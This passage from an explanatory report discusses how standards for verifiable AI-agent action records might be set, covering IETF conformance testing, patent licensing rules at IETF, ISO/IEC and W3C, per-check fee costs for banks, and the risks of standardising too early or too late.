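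The IETF doesn't certify products or run a general conformance programme. To become an Internet Standard, a specification needs wide practical use and at least two independent implementations that work together, though a Proposed Standard normally needs neither. Developers can publish tests themselves, but a company that writes both the leading product and the test can turn its own design choices into requirements. The test's expected results should come from the specification, and competitors should be able to challenge them.

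Tests also have blind spots. A verifier could pass all 100 cases and mishandle the next kind of chip.

Patents can stop a developer from using a standard that anyone can read. The IETF requires participants to disclose patents they know may cover their contributions, but it doesn't require every owner to offer a free licence. ISO and IEC accept patented technology if the owner promises to license it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which may include a fee. W3C generally requires the companies that work on a standard to license their essential patents for free.

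Even a small fee could matter a great deal for verification. At one cent per check, a bank that checked 5 million payments a year would pay €50,000. A large bank might not notice, but a volunteer project that gave away a verifier would have no income to pay a fee for every copy. Even if all of TRACE's backers promised free patent licences, the promise wouldn't cover patents owned by anyone outside the project.

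### Too early or too late

Standardising too early can fix a design before engineers understand the problem. A standard that required one record per session would have become awkward within weeks of the Model Context Protocol removing sessions in July 2026. According to Biometric Update, Galluzzo said that standards are normally much more mature when the NCCoE starts this sort of project. The NCCoE asked for so much feedback first because these standards were less mature than usual.

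Waiting also causes problems, because companies become locked in to private record formats. The largest supplier's format may then become the standard by default, whether or not it serves the people who need to check the records. Waiting can also delay legal duties, as in the EU, where legislators set duties before the supporting standards were ready and then had to postpone those duties.

One of the two industry coalitions that commented on NIST's agent work wants early standards and frequent revisions, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. This approach suits companies that can update their software every few months, but it is harder for a bank that may have to check a payment record seven years later. The bank would need to keep the rules and software for every version it had accepted.

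Signatures, nonces and hashes are stable enough to standardise now, because they predate AI agents and will probably outlast today's frameworks. Tool descriptions and delegation between agents are changing much faster, so they belong in separate profiles with their own version numbers. EAT already allows such profiles. The bank could then adopt a new profile for agent actions without replacing the software that checks the chip's signature.
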